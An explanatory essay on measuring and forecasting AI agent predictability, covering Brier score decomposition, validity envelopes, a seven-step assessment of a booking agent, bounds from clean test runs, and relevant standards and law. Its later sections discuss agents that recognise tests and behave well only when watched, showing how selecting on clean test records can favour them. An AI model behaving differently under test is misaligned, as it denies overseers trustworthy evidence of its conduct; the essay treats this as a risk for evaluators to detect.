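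The left side is the best score for someone who knows only the average. The first term on the right is the best score for someone who knows the agent's chance on every task, and the variance is how much that knowledge improves the score. For the third agent, the two terms are 0.12 and 0.04.

An assessor can estimate the first term by repeating each task, without a theory of why the agent fails. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is $c(n-c)/\big(n(n-1)\big)$, and she averages these estimates over the tasks. Suppose the average is 0.12 and her best forecaster has a loss of 0.125. Learning more about the tasks can then barely lower the loss. To lower it much further, she would need a more consistent agent or information about the particular run, such as whether the airline's site is working.

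### Where the agent can be trusted

An operator doesn't need an agent that works everywhere if she can tell where it will work. The *validity envelope* is the largest part of the expected mixture of tasks, systems and users on which the average validity is at least $\omega$ and the forecaster's average loss is at most $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ge\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p,v)\big]\le\sigma$$

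With $\omega$ at 0.95 and $\sigma$ at 0.04, the envelope is empty for the agent that fails at random, because no group of requests has a success rate above 80%. For the agent that fails on train connections, the envelope includes every request without a train connection.

The limit $\sigma$ has to be below $\omega(1-\omega)$ to require any knowledge of individual tasks. Anyone who forecasts 95% for every task in a group with a 95% success rate will have a loss of $0.95\times0.05$, or 0.0475, so a limit of 0.05 would add nothing to the first condition.

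The envelope can also contain tasks that are certain to fail, because both conditions concern averages. The agent that fails on train connections succeeds on 80% of all requests. If the envelope contains the successful requests plus train requests that make up another 4.2% of all requests, the success rate is still $80/84.2$, or 95%, and the loss is still zero because the forecaster predicts every failure. The largest envelope, as defined, therefore includes these train requests. An operator can exclude them by setting a minimum probability of success for each task and rejecting any task with a lower forecast.

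One experiment tested such a rule on four versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Researchers trained a small forecaster to predict whether GPT-3 would correctly convert messy data into a standard format, and rejected tasks with a forecast chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the remaining ones, still far below what most operators would accept. GPT-3's own estimates of its success were slightly more accurate, but getting them required running GPT-3 first, while the small forecaster could reject a task before that cost was incurred.

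### An assessment in seven steps

For the booking agent, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the behaviour and the level of detail. Nobody can score the forecast "the agent is safe", but anyone with the logs can score "the agent will send the passport number to someone other than the airline during this booking".
2. Fix the conditions. Write down the versions of the model and harness, the source of the tasks, the tools, and what the forecaster is allowed to see and spend.
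3. Record a probability for each task before running the agent, together with the rules for grading the result.
4. Run each task several times.
5. Vary the conditions. Reword requests, take an airline's site offline, and include kinds of trip that the forecaster hasn't met. Forecast these results beforehand too.
6. Score the forecasts against simple baselines.
7. Check the forecasts again once people are using the agent.

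How detailed a forecast should be depends on the decision it will inform. For a traveller worried about her passport number, forecasting each click would add a lot of work and no useful information.

Varying the conditions tests the forecasting method as well as the agent. ADeLe, a method reviewed in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities and uses the ratings to forecast the results of 15 language models. On familiar kinds of task, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts also scored 84%, so this measure alone would not have shown any difference between the two methods. On unfamiliar tasks, ADeLe's score fell to 81% and the fine-tuned model's to 79%. The fine-tuned model also had a larger calibration error on both kinds of task,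 and the gap between the methods was wider on the unfamiliar ones.

How impressive a forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline. In a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics, agents navigated a simulated world to find rewards, and researchers then tried to predict which agent would succeed at which task:

| Forecast based on | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The most common result, stated with certainty | 0.453 |
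| The success rate of all agents together | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The agent and all features of the task | 0.148 |

The best forecaster had a loss 67% lower than the first baseline, but only 16% lower than the third. The first is a poor choice because it makes predictions with certainty and is wrong 45% of the time, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. Each agent's own success rate is a fairer baseline, since anyone with the agent's past results can calculate it. An assessor should also include the previous version's record and the average of similar systems, which did surprisingly well in the studies of language models. Using only three features, the reward's size, distance and position, gave nearly the same score as using every feature.

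The last step needs a rule for when to act, because without one it is easy to explain away bad results. Suppose the assessor forecasts that 2% of bookings will fail. If the forecast is right, she should expect about 10 failures in the first 500 bookings, and the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.3%. She can therefore decide in advance to stop and investigate if failures reach 20.

An assessor should repeat the assessment whenever someone changes the agent. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a modification just before deployment can make all the earlier validation worthless. Validation can also lose its value gradually if the agent learns while people use it, and they note that some adaptive systems eventually malfunction and need resetting. An agent that runs for months without a reset has more time to drift from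 its design and to meet conditions that no tester tried.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Testers often report that a harm never occurred. What this shows depends on the number of runs. If an agent causes the harm with probability $p$ in each run, independently, it will complete $n$ runs without causing it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

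$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%, or 1 in 333. A rate of 1 in 500 is still possible, because an agent with that rate would get through 1,000 runs with no harmful case 13.5% of the time.

| Rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
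| 1 in 500 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

Even one harmful case raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. A low bound can still allow a lot of harm, since a rate of 0.3% over a million uses means 3,000 harmful cases.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 tasks, each repeated 50 times, and that the harm depends entirely on the task. The tester has only 20 independent observations, and the bound is about 14%. Repeating a task helps her measure how much the agent's behaviour varies on it, but she usually needs more tasks to find a rare harm. If the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, even a million runs without harm are weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

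The Brier score is nearly useless for rare harms. If a harm occurs in 1 run out of 1,000, a forecaster who is always certain of "no harm" scores 0.001, close to a perfect 0, but misses every case. An assessor should report an upper bound on the rate of harm. If harmful runs have occurred, the assessor should also report what share of them the forecaster flagged beforehand and how many harmless runs were flagged.

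Assessors don't need to sample an agent's behavior for harms that a designer can block outright, as the separate payment program does with overspending. A proof that the block works usually takes less effort than 3 million test runs and gives a stronger guarantee.

### What standards and rules require

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, treats predictability as a separate property from robustness, reliability and explainability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases the standard's definition as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome. Like the formal measure, this definition makes predictability depend on who is forecasting. But as paraphrased, it includes no score or budget, so two assessors could apply it to the same agent and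 disagree.

Predictability is easy to confuse with reliability and stability. The same standard defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as quoted by BIS, India's national standards body. An agent that sends every passport number to a stranger is predictable but not reliable, because nobody intended that behaviour. A draft ISO/IEC standard defines stability as the ability to produce the same output when the input changes in specified ways. An agent can be predictable without being stable. For example, if an agent always asks the traveller before using another airline's site, its output changes when the first site goes down, but the change is easy to foresee.

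Military use makes the question more urgent. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), summarises the common demand as "AI should do what we expect it to do". This can have an operational sense or a technical one, in which a system is predictable if it performs in the field as it did in tests. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems can't always be expected to do so, because of problems with data, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. *AI in the Military Domain* (UNIDIR, 2025) repeats the concern and adds that poor or biased data may lead to violations of international law.

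Predictability in the operational sense requires the people who deploy a system to anticipate what it will do in a particular place and situation. A drone could recognise vehicles as accurately as it did in every test, yet its commander may still not know which vehicles it will meet or what its actions will lead to. The question in the 2020 study is what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", and an average over all uses can't answer it. The validity envelope comes closer because it describes where forecasts are good enough, but someone still has to choose $\omega$ and $\sigma$, and a limit that is acceptable for booking flights would be far too loose for a weapon.

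Some legal requirements overlap with parts of this assessment. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Providers will also have to monitor the systems after release and tell users what accuracy to expect and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. The list of circumstances resembles an informal validity envelope. However, a provider could apparently meet these duties with an average accuracy and some warnings, without showing that anyone can forecast which cases will fail.

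Standards also include checks after release. ISO/IEC 22989 lists monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation among the stages of a system's life cycle, and an earlier ISO/IEC technical report (2020) places predictability under testing and evaluation.

### Should predictability come before performance?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* claims that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal, which is hard to dispute. It also makes the much stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance. Which should come first depends on how much harm failures would cause and on what the operator can do with a forecast.

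Suppose a travel office earns 10 from a successful booking and loses $L$ on a failed one. One agent succeeds on 80% of requests, and the office can foresee every failure, so it declines those requests and earns 8 per request on average. A rival agent succeeds on 90% but fails at random, so it earns $9-0.1L$ on average. The predictable agent is better if $L$ is above 10. If a clerk can take over the declined requests for a profit of 5 each, the predictable agent earns 9 and is better whenever failures cost anything. For restaurant suggestions, where a failure costs almost nothing and nobody wants to pay a clerk, the office should choose the rival.

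The choice arises with real systems too. In the Animal-AI Olympics, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests plotting accuracy against predictability and says that Juohmaru might be preferable. This is more moderate than giving predictability priority, because the operator decides how much accuracy to give up for predictability.

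A system that always fails, or always does harm, has an unpredictability of zero. The paper acknowledges this and recommends looking for systems that are predictable and also perform well. Predictable harm is still often easier to deal with than erratic harm. If an agent leaks the passport number in every booking, the operator will notice and can stop using it, whereas a leak in 1 booking out of 1,000 may continue for months. But predictability protects travellers only if the operator acts on the forecast, and she may have little reason to if the harm falls on someone else. An assessment should therefore always report how often the harm occurs alongside how well people can forecast it.

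Making a system simpler doesn't necessarily make its successes easier to predict. The paper describes a hypothetical program that is meant to sort customer complaints into five departments but sends every complaint to the same one, which is the right department for 15% of them. Anyone can predict exactly what the program will do, but predicting which complaints it will send to the right department requires working out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the program was supposed to do. With Deep Blue, by contrast, it was easy to predict that it would win but hard to predict its moves.

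For the same reason, a task that calls for novelty needn't conflict with predictability. Someone who asks for an original marketing speech wants to know that it will follow her outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade its audience, but she doesn't want to be able to predict the words. Novelty does conflict with predictability when it lies in the methods an agent uses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that "creativity" in a system's behaviour and goals can bring greater benefits but also increases the safety risk. They list a restricted range of behaviour among the features that can make a system easier to examine. A research agent limited to familiar methods would be easier to oversee, but it would miss any discovery that requires a new method.

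Regular behaviour can also help an opponent. If a payment-checking agent inspects every payment above €1,000 and no others, a fraudster who learns this will make payments of €999. The agent's actions remain predictable, but the old forecast of how much fraud it will catch no longer holds. If it instead inspects a random 10% of all payments, nobody can predict which ones, but it has an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of catching at least one of a fraudster's 20 fraudulent payments, provided that an inspection always reveals the fraud. The designer gives up exact prediction to make a general prediction more secure. Publishing a validity envelope creates a similar problem, because it shows attackers which requests the agent handles badly.

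The most serious problem for the stronger claim is that a system might behave well only when tested. Such a system would look safe and highly predictable, so a developer who selects for predictability in tests may select it. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 recognises tests and never misbehaves in them, while the other 99 misbehave in 0.5% of their runs, whether or not they are being tested. Each ordinary candidate has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without misbehaving, so about 60% of the candidates with clean records will be ones that recognise tests. A stricter test makes this worse, with the share rising to more than 99% after 2,000 runs. To tell the two kinds apart, the developer needs evidence from real use, or from conditions that the system can't distinguish from real use.
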